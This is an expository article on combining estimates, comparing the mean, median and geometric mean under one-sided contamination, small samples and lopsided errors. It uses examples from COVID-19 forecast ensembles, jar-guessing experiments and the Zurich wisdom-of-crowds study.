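Tukey's bad estimates are centred on the truth, so they make the combined value noisier without biasing it. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) notes that the theory often requires this kind of symmetry. Real faults can be one-sided, as when a form asks for kilograms and some people answer in pounds. Peter Huber allowed for this in a 1964 paper, reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992). In his model, a share 1 − ε of the estimates follows a known distribution, such as the normal, and the remaining share ε can follow any distribution.

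Suppose θ is 100, σ is 10, and 100 out of 1,000 estimates are far too high. The median sits at about the 500th place, and since all the wild values are above it, the 500 estimates below it are all sound. They make up 500/900, or 55.6 percent, of the sound ones. A normal curve has 55.6 percent of its area below a point 0.14σ above its centre, so the median is about 101.4. In general, the shift b satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of the curve below a given point. Solving for b gives the formula in Loh's slides:

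b = σ × Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

The table compares this shift with the shift in the mean when σ = 10 and the bad estimates are all too high by the same amount.

| Share of bad estimates | Shift in the median | Shift in the mean if they are 10 too high | Shift in the mean if they are 1,000 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.19 | 2.0 | 200 |
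| 40% | 9.67 | 4.0 | 400 |

Bad values can shift the median only so far, however large they are, but the shift grows with their number. When 40 percent of the estimates are bad, the median is off by almost a full standard deviation, and the shift grows without limit as ε approaches one half, the breakdown point.

The table also shows that estimates don't have to be wildly wrong to shift the median. Estimates 10 too high shift it as much as estimates 1,000 too high would, and they shift it more than they shift the mean. A value 10 too high is only one standard deviation out, so nobody would notice it as an outlier. *Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) proves that, in large samples, bad values do the median the greatest possible harm once they all lie slightly to one side of the truth, and that the distance needed shrinks as n grows.

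Collecting more estimates doesn't reduce the shift. When 10 percent of the values are too high, the median is centred on 101.4 with either 100 or 10,000 estimates, though its standard error falls from about 1.4 to 0.14. For small ε the shift is about 1.25εσ, and the median's ordinary standard error is about 1.25σ/√n. The two are equal when ε = 1/√n, or when √n of the values are bad in the same direction. Ten such values in 100 therefore shift the median by about one standard error, as do 100 in 10,000 or 1,000 in a million. In samples larger than a million, one-sided errors in a tenth of a percent of the values can shift the median by more than its standard error.

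Even so, the median has the smallest maximum bias of any rule that shifts along with the data, a result that Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit to Huber's 1964 paper. No such rule can do better because some mixtures of good and bad estimates fit two different true values equally well. Suppose we draw two normal curves with σ = 10, centred on 98.6 and 101.4, take the higher of the two at every point, and multiply the result by 0.9. The area under this new curve is 1, so it can be the distribution of a set of estimates. It fits a true value of 98.6 with 10 percent of bad estimates on the high side, and it fits a true value of 101.4 equally well with 10 percent on the low side. Even with an unlimited number of estimates, we couldn't tell which is right. Any rule that gives a single answer must be off by at least 1.4 in one of the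 two cases, and the median, which is 100 here, is off by 1.4 in both.

Some other rules have a slightly larger maximum bias than the median but are less noisy, so the median isn't always the best choice when some estimates are bad. One example is the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme estimates before averaging.

### Why COVID-19 forecasters gave up the mean

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from dozens of research teams and combined them into one "ensemble" forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published. Each team supplied quantiles, which are values that it expected the true figure to stay below with given probabilities. The Hub combined the forecasts separately at each quantile, using the mean until July 2020, when it switched to the median.

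The Hub changed its method because some forecasts were absurd. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) attributes them to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that reacted badly to odd data. In the first months the Hub's staff removed such forecasts by hand, but they no longer needed to after the change.

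In one week of February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of deaths that had happened earlier. About a third of the forecasts submitted that week treated these as new deaths and predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported, according to Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The median forecast stayed reasonable, but an experimental mean weighted by each team's past accuracy did not, even though it gave the inflated forecasts little weight. If the sound forecasts had been normally distributed, then by the formula above, the median would have shifted by at most 0.67σ with a third of the values bad. But the bad forecasts had a common cause, and if the batch of deaths had misled more than half of the teams, the median would have failed too.

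The Hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts made up of quantiles. Lower scores are better. In the first comparison, *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (Brooks, Ray and colleagues, 2020), the median scored as well as or better than the mean on nearly every date. Over the longer period covered by the 2022 study, the two scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, usually because one team had issued an extreme forecast.

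The clearest published figures come from Europe. A sister project there made the same change on 26 July 2021, after extreme forecasts had made the mean's range of uncertainty implausibly wide. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, later applied both rules to a year of forecasts for 32 countries. A score of 1 in the table means a rule did as well as a forecast that repeats the latest weekly figure.

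| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

For deaths up to three weeks ahead, the mean forecast was worse than assuming no change. For cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly better than the median. Weighting the teams by past scores lowered the mean's score for deaths one week ahead from 1.81 to 0.65, which suggests that a few poor forecasters were mostly responsible for the mean's high score.

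The median helps less when wild forecasts are rare. In *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics*, the median ensemble scored 0.34 and the mean ensemble 0.35. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* reports that in a forecasting course taught by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, the mean of the students' forecasts on five questions did better than 91.5 percent of the students, and the median did better than 68.4 percent. Five questions are a small test, but the result is consistent with the median being less efficient when errors are well behaved.

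### When the extreme estimate is the right one

The median gives an extreme estimate almost no influence, whether it is a blunder or the only correct answer. In July 2021, as the Delta variant began to spread, only one model in the US Hub predicted rapid growth in cases, and it had the best score for those weeks by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues found that two or fewer forecasters accurately predicted the growth at the start of successive waves. The median forecasts of cases in their study also tended to be too low.

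The mean would have helped only a little. Suppose 19 forecasters predict 100,000 cases and one correctly predicts 200,000. The median is 100,000 and the mean is 105,000, so the mean's error is 5% smaller. To do much better, the Hub would have had to know in advance which forecaster to trust.

Past accuracy was a poor guide to which forecasts would go wrong. The model that had predicted the Delta wave kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks after its success it had the worst score of all. Its weight, when based on recent scores, rose just as its forecasts went wrong. Ray and colleagues also considered screening out extreme forecasts before combining them, but saw a risk of discarding the few correct ones. Some earlier forecasts of exponential growth that never came had looked much like the successful forecasts of the Omicron wave in January 2022.

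## How few estimates are too few?

With one estimate, the mean and the median both equal that estimate. With two, both are the point halfway between them. If one weighing gives 100 kg and another gives 500 kg, the mean and the median are both 300 kg, and you can't tell from these two numbers alone which weighing went wrong. The median can exclude a wild value only when other estimates outnumber it, which requires at least three estimates in total.

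Chemists commonly analyse a raw material only two or three times. Visagie and Lombard (2019), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest*, describe the usual routines. Some laboratories average two measurements. Others take three and average the two closest. Still others take two and, if the results differ by more than a set amount, take a third and average it with whichever of the first two is closer to it.

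Whether that last routine removes a faulty measurement depends on the shape of the errors. If they are normal, two results that lie far apart are usually on opposite sides of the true value and about equally far from it, so averaging the third with one of them tends to give a value that is off to one side. Visagie and Lombard calculated that in such cases the distribution of the final value has two peaks, one on each side of the true value. With Laplace errors, whose distribution is sharply peaked, one result is more often close to the true value and the other far off, and the final value's distribution has a single peak at the true value.

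### The chance of a bad majority

Suppose each estimate is bad with probability ε, independently of the others. Among three estimates, bad ones form a majority if exactly two are bad, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

If each estimate is independently bad with probability ε = 0.2, the chance that at least two of three are bad is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4 percent. For any odd number n of estimates, the chance that more than half are bad is the sum of n!/(k!(n − k)!) × εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k larger than n/2.

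| Number of estimates | Bad majority, ε = 0.2 | Bad majority, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 15.4% |
| 101 | less than one in a billion | about 2% |

Eleven estimates are plenty when one in five is bad on average, but when two in five are, there is a one-in-four chance that most of the eleven are bad. If more than half of all estimates are bad, adding more makes a bad majority more likely. At ε = 0.6, the chance of a bad majority rises from 65 percent with three estimates to 98 percent with 101.

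A bad majority can make the median arbitrarily wrong only if enough of the bad estimates err in the same direction. The table gives the risk in the worst case, in which they all do. If each bad estimate is instead equally likely to be far too high or far too low, then at ε = 0.4 each estimate has a probability of 0.2 of being far too high. The median is far too high only if more than half of the estimates are. For 11 estimates that chance is 1.2 percent, and it is the same on the low side, so the total risk is 2.3 percent instead of 24.7. However, the table assumes that the blunders are independent, so it can understate the risk when a single fault spoils many estimates at once. Such a fault can produce a bad majority in a group of any size.

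In a small group, the median gives limited protection against a bad estimate, even when most of the estimates are sound. If one of three estimates is far too high, the median is the larger of the two sound ones. With normal errors and σ = 10, that is on average 5.6 too high. If one of 11 estimates is far too high, the median is the sixth-lowest of the ten sound ones, which is on average only 1.2 too high.

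### What the median costs in a small group

For normal errors, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is about 0.637 in large groups. It is higher in small groups because the median and mean are identical for one or two estimates. For three estimates, the variance of the median is σ²(1 − √3/π), or 0.449σ², against 0.333σ² for the mean, so the median's efficiency is 0.743. For five it is 0.697. The table gives standard errors for σ = 10, using the ratios in the National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation*, which Churchill Eisenhart and two colleagues published in 1963.

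| Number of normal estimates | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the median | Efficiency of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 6.70 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 5.36 | 0.697 |
| 11 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 0.663 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 0.648 |
| 95 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 0.639 |

With three estimates, using the median instead of the mean raises the standard error by less than 1, while a single blunder of 100 would move the mean by 33. The median is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks blunders are at all likely.

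The median's advantage under heavy-tailed errors is also smaller in small groups. For Laplace errors, the median is twice as efficient as the mean when n is large, but only 1.14 times as efficient with five estimates and 1.04 times with three. The advantage comes from the dense peak of estimates at θ, and the middle one of three estimates often lies some way from that peak. With σ = 10 and three Laplace estimates, the mean falls within 11.7 of θ in 95 percent of cases, and the median within 11.8. With 11 estimates, the margins are 6.0 for the mean and 5.4 for the median.

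Extreme values are so common among Cauchy errors that the median is much more accurate than the mean with as few as three estimates. If half of the errors lie between −1 and 1, a single estimate falls within 12.7 of θ in 95 percent of cases, and so does the mean of any number of them. According to the National Bureau of Standards tables, the 95 percent margin for the median is 3.28 with three estimates, 2.02 with five and 1.11 with 11. The large-n formula would give 1.78 for three, so it greatly overstates the reliability of the median of a very small group.

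### Why a few estimates can't show the shape of their errors

Choosing between the mean and the median on these grounds requires knowing whether the errors are heavy-tailed, which is hard to tell from a few estimates. Tukey's mixture, with one bad estimate in ten, is hard to recognise even among 20 estimates. Among groups of five, 59 percent contain no bad estimate, and only about one in six contains an error larger than 3σ. A single distant value doesn't settle the question either, since it could come from a heavy-tailed distribution or be an isolated mistake.

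Normality tests check whether a sample departs from a normal curve by more than chance would explain. *Normality Tests for Statistical Analysis*, a guide for non-statisticians, warns that small samples most often pass because the tests have little power to detect departures. *Naturalistic sleep tracking in a longitudinal cohort* (2025) simulated samples from a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and far from normal. About two thirds of the samples of seven values passed the normality test, but almost none of the samples of 30 did.

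In a large sample, by contrast, a normality test can detect departures that may be too slight to matter. In an experiment with real data in *Against normality testing* (2023), none of the 14 variables with more than 250 observations passed. Even a moderately large sample may not settle which law the errors follow. Visagie and Lombard tested paired measurements of the ash content of 199 batches of coal against both a normal and a Laplace law of error. If the errors were normal, a fit as poor as the one they found would occur 9 percent of the time, and if they were Laplace, 21 percent. They thought the data slightly favoured Laplace but drew no firm conclusion.

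William Gosset had already accepted this limit in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), which he published under the pen name Student. He worked for the Guinness brewery and often had only a few experiments to judge by. He wrote that a small sample gives "no real information" about how the errors depart from normality, so he assumed a normal curve, partly because its tables were available. He thought only a very extreme departure would cause serious error.

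Student worried that a small sample also gives a poor estimate of σ. If an experimenter calculates σ from ten results and treats it as exact, the normal curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 against the true mean lying more than 1.3 of these calculated standard deviations above the sample mean. The correct odds are about 550 to 1. Student's remedy in routine work was to estimate σ from one long series of repeated experiments or from many pairs of duplicates. The same remedy works for the shape of the error distribution. Someone with five readings from an instrument can learn more about the tails of that distribution from the instrument's past record than from the five readings.

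### An interval that needs only the two sides

It is possible to say how far off the combined value may be without knowing σ or the shape of the errors. The method assumes only that the estimates are independent and that each is equally likely to fall above or below θ. All n estimates then fall above θ with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and all fall below it with the same probability. In every other case θ lies somewhere between the lowest estimate and the highest, so

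probability that the range contains θ = 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1 − 2^(1−n)

If independent estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true value lies between the lowest and highest is 50 percent for two estimates, 75 percent for three and 93.75 percent for five. Each additional estimate halves the chance that the true value lies outside that range.

Narrower intervals follow from the same count. Exactly i of the n estimates fall below θ with probability

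n!/(i!(n − i)!) × (1/2)ⁿ

and θ then lies between the i-th estimate and the next one up. Gott and colleagues give the example of 16 estimates, where θ lies between the eighth and the ninth with probability 12,870/65,536, or 19.6 percent. A seventeenth estimate would fall in that gap only one time in 17, or 5.9 percent, so the estimates locate θ much more closely than they predict the next estimate.

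Adding the probabilities of neighbouring gaps gives the probability that θ lies between any two of the estimates. For 16 estimates, the interval from the fifth to the twelfth contains θ with probability 92.3 percent, and the interval from the fourth to the thirteenth with 97.9 percent. For the earlier list of seven (94, 96, 98, 99, 101, 103 and 123), the full range has a probability of 98.4 percent. Leaving out the lowest and highest gives 96 to 103, with a probability of 87.5 percent, and the outlying 123 then has no effect on the interval. The available probabilities come in steps, so exactly 95 percent is usually impossible. Penn State's *For A Median*, a lesson from a statistics course, shows that with five estimates the probability falls from about 94 percent for the full range to 62.5 percent for the second to the fourth. The lesson advises choosing the interval before collecting the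 data, because the stated probability is no longer reliable if the interval is picked from several afterwards.

Thompson's *On Confidence Ranges for the Median and Other Expectation Distributions* (1936) already treated the case where the form of the distribution is unknown. If five estimates have normal errors, their range is on average only about 8 percent wider than Student's interval with the same probability, which assumes normal errors. With two estimates, Student found that the true mean has an even chance of lying between them, which matches the result from counting how many estimates fall on each side of the true value. Gott and colleagues applied the method to 13 measurements of the Hubble constant that an earlier analysis had combined by a more elaborate method, which weighed how likely each measurement was to be wrong. The earlier analysis gave 74, with 95 percent limits of 66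 and 82. The median was 73, with 97.8 percent limits of 55 and 81, and it did not use the observers' stated errors.

The assumption that each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below θ fails when bad estimates all err in one direction. If a tenth of the estimates are bad and all too high, each estimate falls above θ with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. For five estimates, the chance that the range contains θ falls only from 93.75 to 93.1 percent. The effect is much greater in larger groups, because the interval narrows while the upward shift remains. An interval with a nominal probability of about 95 percent contains θ about 86 percent of the time with 100 estimates and only about 12 percent of the time with 1,000. Yohai and Zamar (2004), in *Robust Nonparametric Inference for the Median*, modified the interval so that it keeps its stated probability whatever the bad values are,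 provided they are a small fraction of the data.

The stated probability is also an average over all the groups of estimates that might have turned up. Suppose two instruments with normal errors and σ = 10 give 100.0 and 100.1. Under the rule, θ has an even chance of lying between them, but anyone who knows σ can see that the readings agree by luck. If nothing else is known about θ, the chance that it lies in that gap is below 1 percent. Over many pairs the rule is still right half the time, because pairs that lie far apart contain θ much more than half the time. People who know something besides the estimates, such as σ, can do better by using it.

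### Weighing the average against what was known before

Suppose the rams in a flock weigh 100 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 5 kg. Visitors guess the weight of one ram, and their guesses are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of four guesses has a standard error of 10 kg. Someone who ignored the visitors and said 100 kg would typically be off by 5 kg.

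A combined value is uninformative when its standard error is large compared with the uncertainty about θ beforehand, which is called the prior standard deviation. An uninformative average still contains some information, and the best use of it is to move the prior value a little way towards it. Write τ for the prior standard deviation, s for the standard error of the average (σ/√n) and w for the weight on the average, so that

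combined value = w × average + (1 − w) × prior value

The error of the combined value is w times the error of the average plus 1 − w times the error of the prior value. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined value is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

A small increase in w raises the first term at the rate 2ws² and lowers the second at the rate 2(1 − w)τ². The variance is smallest where the two rates are equal, which gives

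w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

For four guesses, w = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. For 64 guesses, s is 2.5 and w = 25/(25 + 6.25) = 0.8. If the average guess is 110 kg, the best combined value is 102 kg with four visitors and 108 kg with 64.

| Number of guesses | Standard error of their average | Weight on the average | Standard deviation of the combined value's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.06 | 4.85 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.20 | 4.47 |
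| 16 | 5 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Four guesses reduce the uncertainty only from 5 to 4.47. Since s² is σ²/n, the weight on the visitors' average can also be written as n/(n + σ²/τ²), which here is n/(n + 16). The prior knowledge about the flock counts as much as 16 guesses, so with fewer than 16 visitors the prior value gets more weight than their average. This threshold depends only on σ and τ. If the farmer puts the ram on a scale with σ = 1, a single reading gets a weight of 0.96. If the median is used instead of the mean, its standard error replaces s.

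When the errors and the prior are both normal, no other rule has a smaller average squared error than this weighting. For other distributions it is the best fixed weighting, though a rule that takes the distribution's shape into account may do better. With heavy-tailed errors, for example, an average far from the prior value may deserve less weight than one closer to it, because it probably includes a badly wrong estimate.

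A wrong prior can make the combined value worse than the plain average. Suppose the ram comes from a heavier breed and weighs 130 kg, and nobody has noticed. With four guesses, the combined value would be about 106 kg, which is 24 kg too low, while the plain average would be right on average and typically off by 10 kg. With 64 guesses, the combined value would be about 124 kg, because the prior gets less weight as the number of guesses grows. A moderately wrong prior can still help. With four guesses, the combined value has a smaller average squared error than the plain average as long as the prior value is within about 12 kg of the truth, or 2.4 times the stated prior standard deviation.

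## What if the errors are lopsided?

As n grows, the mean settles on the average of the distribution that the estimates come from, and the median settles on the point with half of that distribution on each side. If the errors are symmetric and unbiased, both are θ. If the errors are skewed, the two usually differ, in which case at most one can be θ, and collecting more estimates only makes the difference clearer.

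Suppose that in a long list of estimates, four in five are 90 and the rest are 140. The median is 90 and the mean is 100. If each person's errors average out to zero, θ is 100 and the median is wrong. If four in five people have the exact answer and the rest are 50 too high, θ is 90 and the mean is wrong. The list is the same in both cases, so you need to know something about how the errors arise to choose between the mean and the median.

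### Estimates that are right on average

A Geiger counter near a weak source clicks at random, on average once every θ = 100 seconds. The time between two successive clicks is an unbiased estimate of θ, but its errors are lopsided. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which the share longer than x is exp(−x/θ), so about 63 percent are shorter than θ and a few are much longer.

The median is the point that half of the gaps exceed:

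exp(−x/θ) = 1/2, so x = θ ln 2 = 0.693θ

The mean of many gaps therefore settles on 100 seconds and the median on 69. The two rules are equally noisy. An exponential distribution with mean θ also has a standard deviation of θ, so the standard error of the mean is θ/√n. The standard error of the median is 1/(2√n f), where f is the density at the median. That density is 1/(2θ), so the formula also gives θ/√n. With 100 gaps, both standard errors are about 10 seconds. With 10,000, they are about 1 second, and the median is about 31 standard errors below the true mean of 100 seconds.

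The median's bias grows with the number of estimates. A single gap is its own median and is right on average. The median of three gaps averages θ(1/3 + 1/2), or 83 seconds, and the median of five averages 78 seconds.

Anyone who knows that the gaps are exponential can correct the median by dividing it by ln 2. The division also magnifies the median's noise, so the corrected median needs about 208 gaps to be as precise as the mean of 100 gaps. If the gaps follow some other skewed distribution, ln 2 is the wrong divisor.

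### Estimates that are off by a random factor

Suppose an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. If θ is 100, a quarter of the estimates might be 50, half 100 and a quarter 200. The median is then 100, but the mean is 112.5 because doubling adds 100 while halving subtracts only 50.

In the standard version of this model, the natural logarithm of an estimate is normal, centred on ln θ, with standard deviation s. Statisticians call such estimates log-normal. Each one equals θ × exp(sZ), where Z is a standard normal number. Half of the values of Z are below zero, so half of the estimates are below θ, and the median finds θ. To get the mean, we average exp(sZ) over the normal curve, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The two exponents add up to

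sz − z²/2 = s²/2 − (z − s)²/2

The last term is a normal curve shifted by s, so its total area is still 1. This leaves the constant factor exp(s²/2), so the mean converges to θ × exp(s²/2). The table gives the result for θ = 100.

| s | About two thirds of estimates lie between | The mean settles on | Share of single estimates closer to θ than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 and 111 | 100.5 | 4% |
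| 0.5 | 61 and 165 | 113 | 21% |
| 1 | 37 and 272 | 165 | 54% |
| 2 | 14 and 739 | 739 | 84% |

When people disagree by 10 percent or so, the mean overshoots the true value by a negligible amount. When they disagree by a factor of seven, the mean of an enormous crowd's estimates is 7.4 times the true value, which is further off than 84 percent of the individual estimates. The largest 2 percent or so of the estimates then make up half of the total.

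### The geometric mean

The skew in this model disappears on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are the same distance from the truth. The geometric mean uses this scale by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting the average back, which is the same as taking the n-th root of the product of the n estimates. The geometric mean of 50, 100 and 200 is 100. For 50, 100 and 400 it is 126, while the arithmetic mean is 183.

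The median of 50, 100 and 400 is 100 on both the original and the logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms keeps the estimates in order. Someone who uses the median therefore doesn't have to decide whether errors add to θ or multiply it, as long as the estimates fall equally often above and below θ. With an even number of estimates, the midpoint between the middle two does depend on the scale, though the difference is small in a large group.

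For log-normal errors, the geometric mean is more accurate than the median, because the logarithms are normal and the mean of normal numbers is more accurate than their median. With s = 1, n = 100 and θ = 100, the geometric mean falls between 82 and 122 in 95 percent of cases, and the median between 78 and 128. If the logarithms have heavy tails, the median can be more accurate. *Crowd control* (2020) reports that the logarithms of people's guesses are usually closer to a Laplace distribution than to a normal one, and recommends the median for that reason.

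Absurdly large values also distort the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. If nine people say 100 and one says 100 million, the arithmetic mean is about 10 million, the geometric mean about 400 and the median 100. But absurdly small values distort the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. A guess of a millionth of the truth lowers it by the same factor as a guess of a million times the truth raises it, and a single zero makes it zero. The geometric mean also has no sensible meaning for quantities that can be negative, such as economic growth.

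The geometric mean is the better choice when the quantity is positive, the errors multiply the true value and are as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, the spread is wide, and there are few outliers on either side.

### Guesses at sweets in a jar

People's guesses at large numbers look roughly log-normal, but they aren't centred on the truth. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018), Kao, Berdahl and colleagues showed 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe one jar each, holding between 54 and 27,852 objects, and offered a prize for the closest guess. The average and standard deviation of the logarithms of the guesses both rose steadily with the logarithm of the true number. The fitted lines give these approximate values for the three fullest jars.

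| Objects in the jar | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| 659 | 560 | 735 |
| 5,897 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| 27,852 | 14,500 | 36,000 |

In the actual guesses, the mean was too high for four of the five jars and the median was too low for four of the five. Most people underestimate, and a few overestimate by so much that they pull the mean above the true value. Neither was consistently more accurate.

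The log-normal model can be extended to lopsided errors by allowing m, the average of ln(estimate/θ), to differ from zero, its value when the logarithms are unbiased. As *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) sets out, the median then converges to θ × exp(m) and the mean to θ × exp(m + s²/2). The median is right when m = 0 and the mean is right when m = −s²/2. For any m between these values, θ lies between the median and the mean. Judged by ratios, the median is closer to θ if m is above −s²/4, and the mean is closer if m is below it.

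Because the bias in the jar guesses followed a pattern, Kao and colleagues could correct for it. In their fitted line, the natural logarithm of the median guess is 0.87 times the natural logarithm of the true number, plus 0.68, so a median guess of 2,000 gives an estimate of about 2,850. They built a similar correction for the mean, and a third rule that searches for the number most likely to have produced the guesses. In simulations, each of the three had a smaller error than each of five standard rules, including the mean, the median and the geometric mean, in 58 to 78 percent of trials.

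The simulated guesses came from the same fitted lines as the corrections, which makes the corrections look better than they are. When the trials used real guesses instead, the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard rules, and the corrections needed about 200 earlier guesses before they were worth using. They also apply only to jars, so 0.87 and 0.68 should not be expected to hold for other quantities, such as the length of a river.

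### Six questions in Zurich

The best-known evidence on lopsided guesses comes from a laboratory experiment at ETH Zürich, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In sessions of 12, 144 students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland. They earned money for answers within 10, 20 or 40 percent of the truth. The table shows the results of applying three rules to everyone's first answer.

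| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Border with Italy, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

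The arithmetic mean was too high on all six questions, by between 59 and 1,357 percent, even after the researchers had removed ten values. Five of those came from a student who had apparently confused metres with kilometres, and four looked like jokes. The geometric mean was closer to the true value than the median on five questions, but both were too low on all six. On the question about rapes, the median was off by slightly more than the arithmetic mean.

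Lorenz and colleagues found that the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than a student's first answer in only 21.3 percent of cases. When they took logarithms of everything, the average was closer in 77.1 percent. The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the second calculation changes both how answers are averaged and how errors are measured. It measures errors as ratios, so an answer ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. The study also used only six questions, and an average that is 55 percent too low is not accurate by most standards.

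Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for some questions, the group's mean for others, and all 12 answers for the rest. Seeing other answers made the group's answers more alike without making their average significantly more accurate, and it left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. The students still became more confident. Most answers were too low, but the skew usually made the mean far too high, so seeing the mean drew the answers slightly upward, towards the truth.

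Lopsided answers are common outside Zurich too. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, pooled four experiments, including the one in Zurich, with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks. A log-normal curve fitted most sets of first answers better than a normal curve did. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, a test failed to reject the log-normal shape for 84 percent of 32 questions. That is weaker support, since such a test can fail to reject a wrong shape when the sample is small.

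### Two larger studies

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected about 510,000 responses from 1,707 Americans recruited online. Their 1,000 questions covered 50 subjects, from the populations of countries to the prices of products, and 400 of them asked for a number. For those 400, they took the median as the crowd's answer, and its accuracy ranked on average at the 66th percentile of the individual answers.

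Any median beats about half of the individuals, so only the 16 points above 50 reflect how well this crowd did. If answers were normally distributed and unbiased, the median of 100 of them would rank at about the 92nd percentile on average. A median at the 66th percentile is off by about half the standard deviation of a single answer. With more than 100 people per question, chance can't explain misses that large, so the crowd must have leaned to one side on many questions.

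The crowd did much better over a whole subject of 20 questions, ranking at the 86th percentile for numerical answers. Individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was steadily decent. The gain was largest in subjects without real experts. The crowd's rank rose by 32 points for retail prices and by 13 for country populations, where some people consistently knew more than others.

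Simoiu and colleagues also tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. When participants saw the running median, the crowd's average rank on numerical questions slipped from 66 to 63, apparently because poor early answers could mislead later participants. But the average relative error was slightly lower, at 0.19 instead of 0.22, so whether seeing the median helped depends on the measure. The study can't be used to compare the mean with the median because it didn't compute the mean.

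The median and the mean nearly tied when compared on forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The comparison covered 20 economic indicators, each forecast for the current quarter and the next four by an average of 35 economists. The forecasts were often lopsided, but Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that the longer tail was on the high side about as often as on the low side, so the mean had no general tendency to overshoot.

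The two rules also had little room to differ. The mean and the median of any list are at most one standard deviation apart, because the gap between them can't exceed the average distance of the estimates from the median. That distance is no larger than the average distance from the mean, which is no larger than the standard deviation. So when forecasters agree closely, their mean and median are close too, however lopsided the forecasts. In this survey a randomly chosen forecaster missed by 22 percent on average and the mean of the panel by 20 percent, so most of the error was common to the whole panel. We can learn little from the near-tie about questions on which people disagree by a factor of ten.

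Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, argues that the skew of a crowd's judgments can reveal which way the crowd is wrong. In his model, people start from a typical value and adjust it as they take in evidence. If the truth is far from typical, the judgments form a tail, and its size and direction indicate the crowd's error. He tested this on 3,053 surveys about the US economy. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found almost no correlation (0.03) between the amount of skew and the size of the error, but they ignored whether the crowd was too high or too low. Nash's claim is about direction, so it could be true even if that correlation is zero.

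### Choosing the average after seeing the answer

The Zurich study set off a dispute about whether picking the geometric mean was fair. The journalist Jonah Lehrer had cited the study as evidence that crowds are wise. His example was the number of new inhabitants of Zurich, for which the median estimate was 10,000 and the true number was 10,067, but this was by far the most accurate of the six medians. The neuroscientist Peter Freed replied that the arithmetic means were very inaccurate, and the physicist Chad Orzel answered that nobody should use an arithmetic mean on data of this shape.

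In Rough Type's *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds*, the writer Nick Carr said that using the geometric mean was reasonable statistics, but that it produced "the wisdom of statisticians" and no longer that of the crowd. This is partly a dispute about words, since any way of reducing 144 guesses to one number, including the arithmetic mean, is a statistical procedure.

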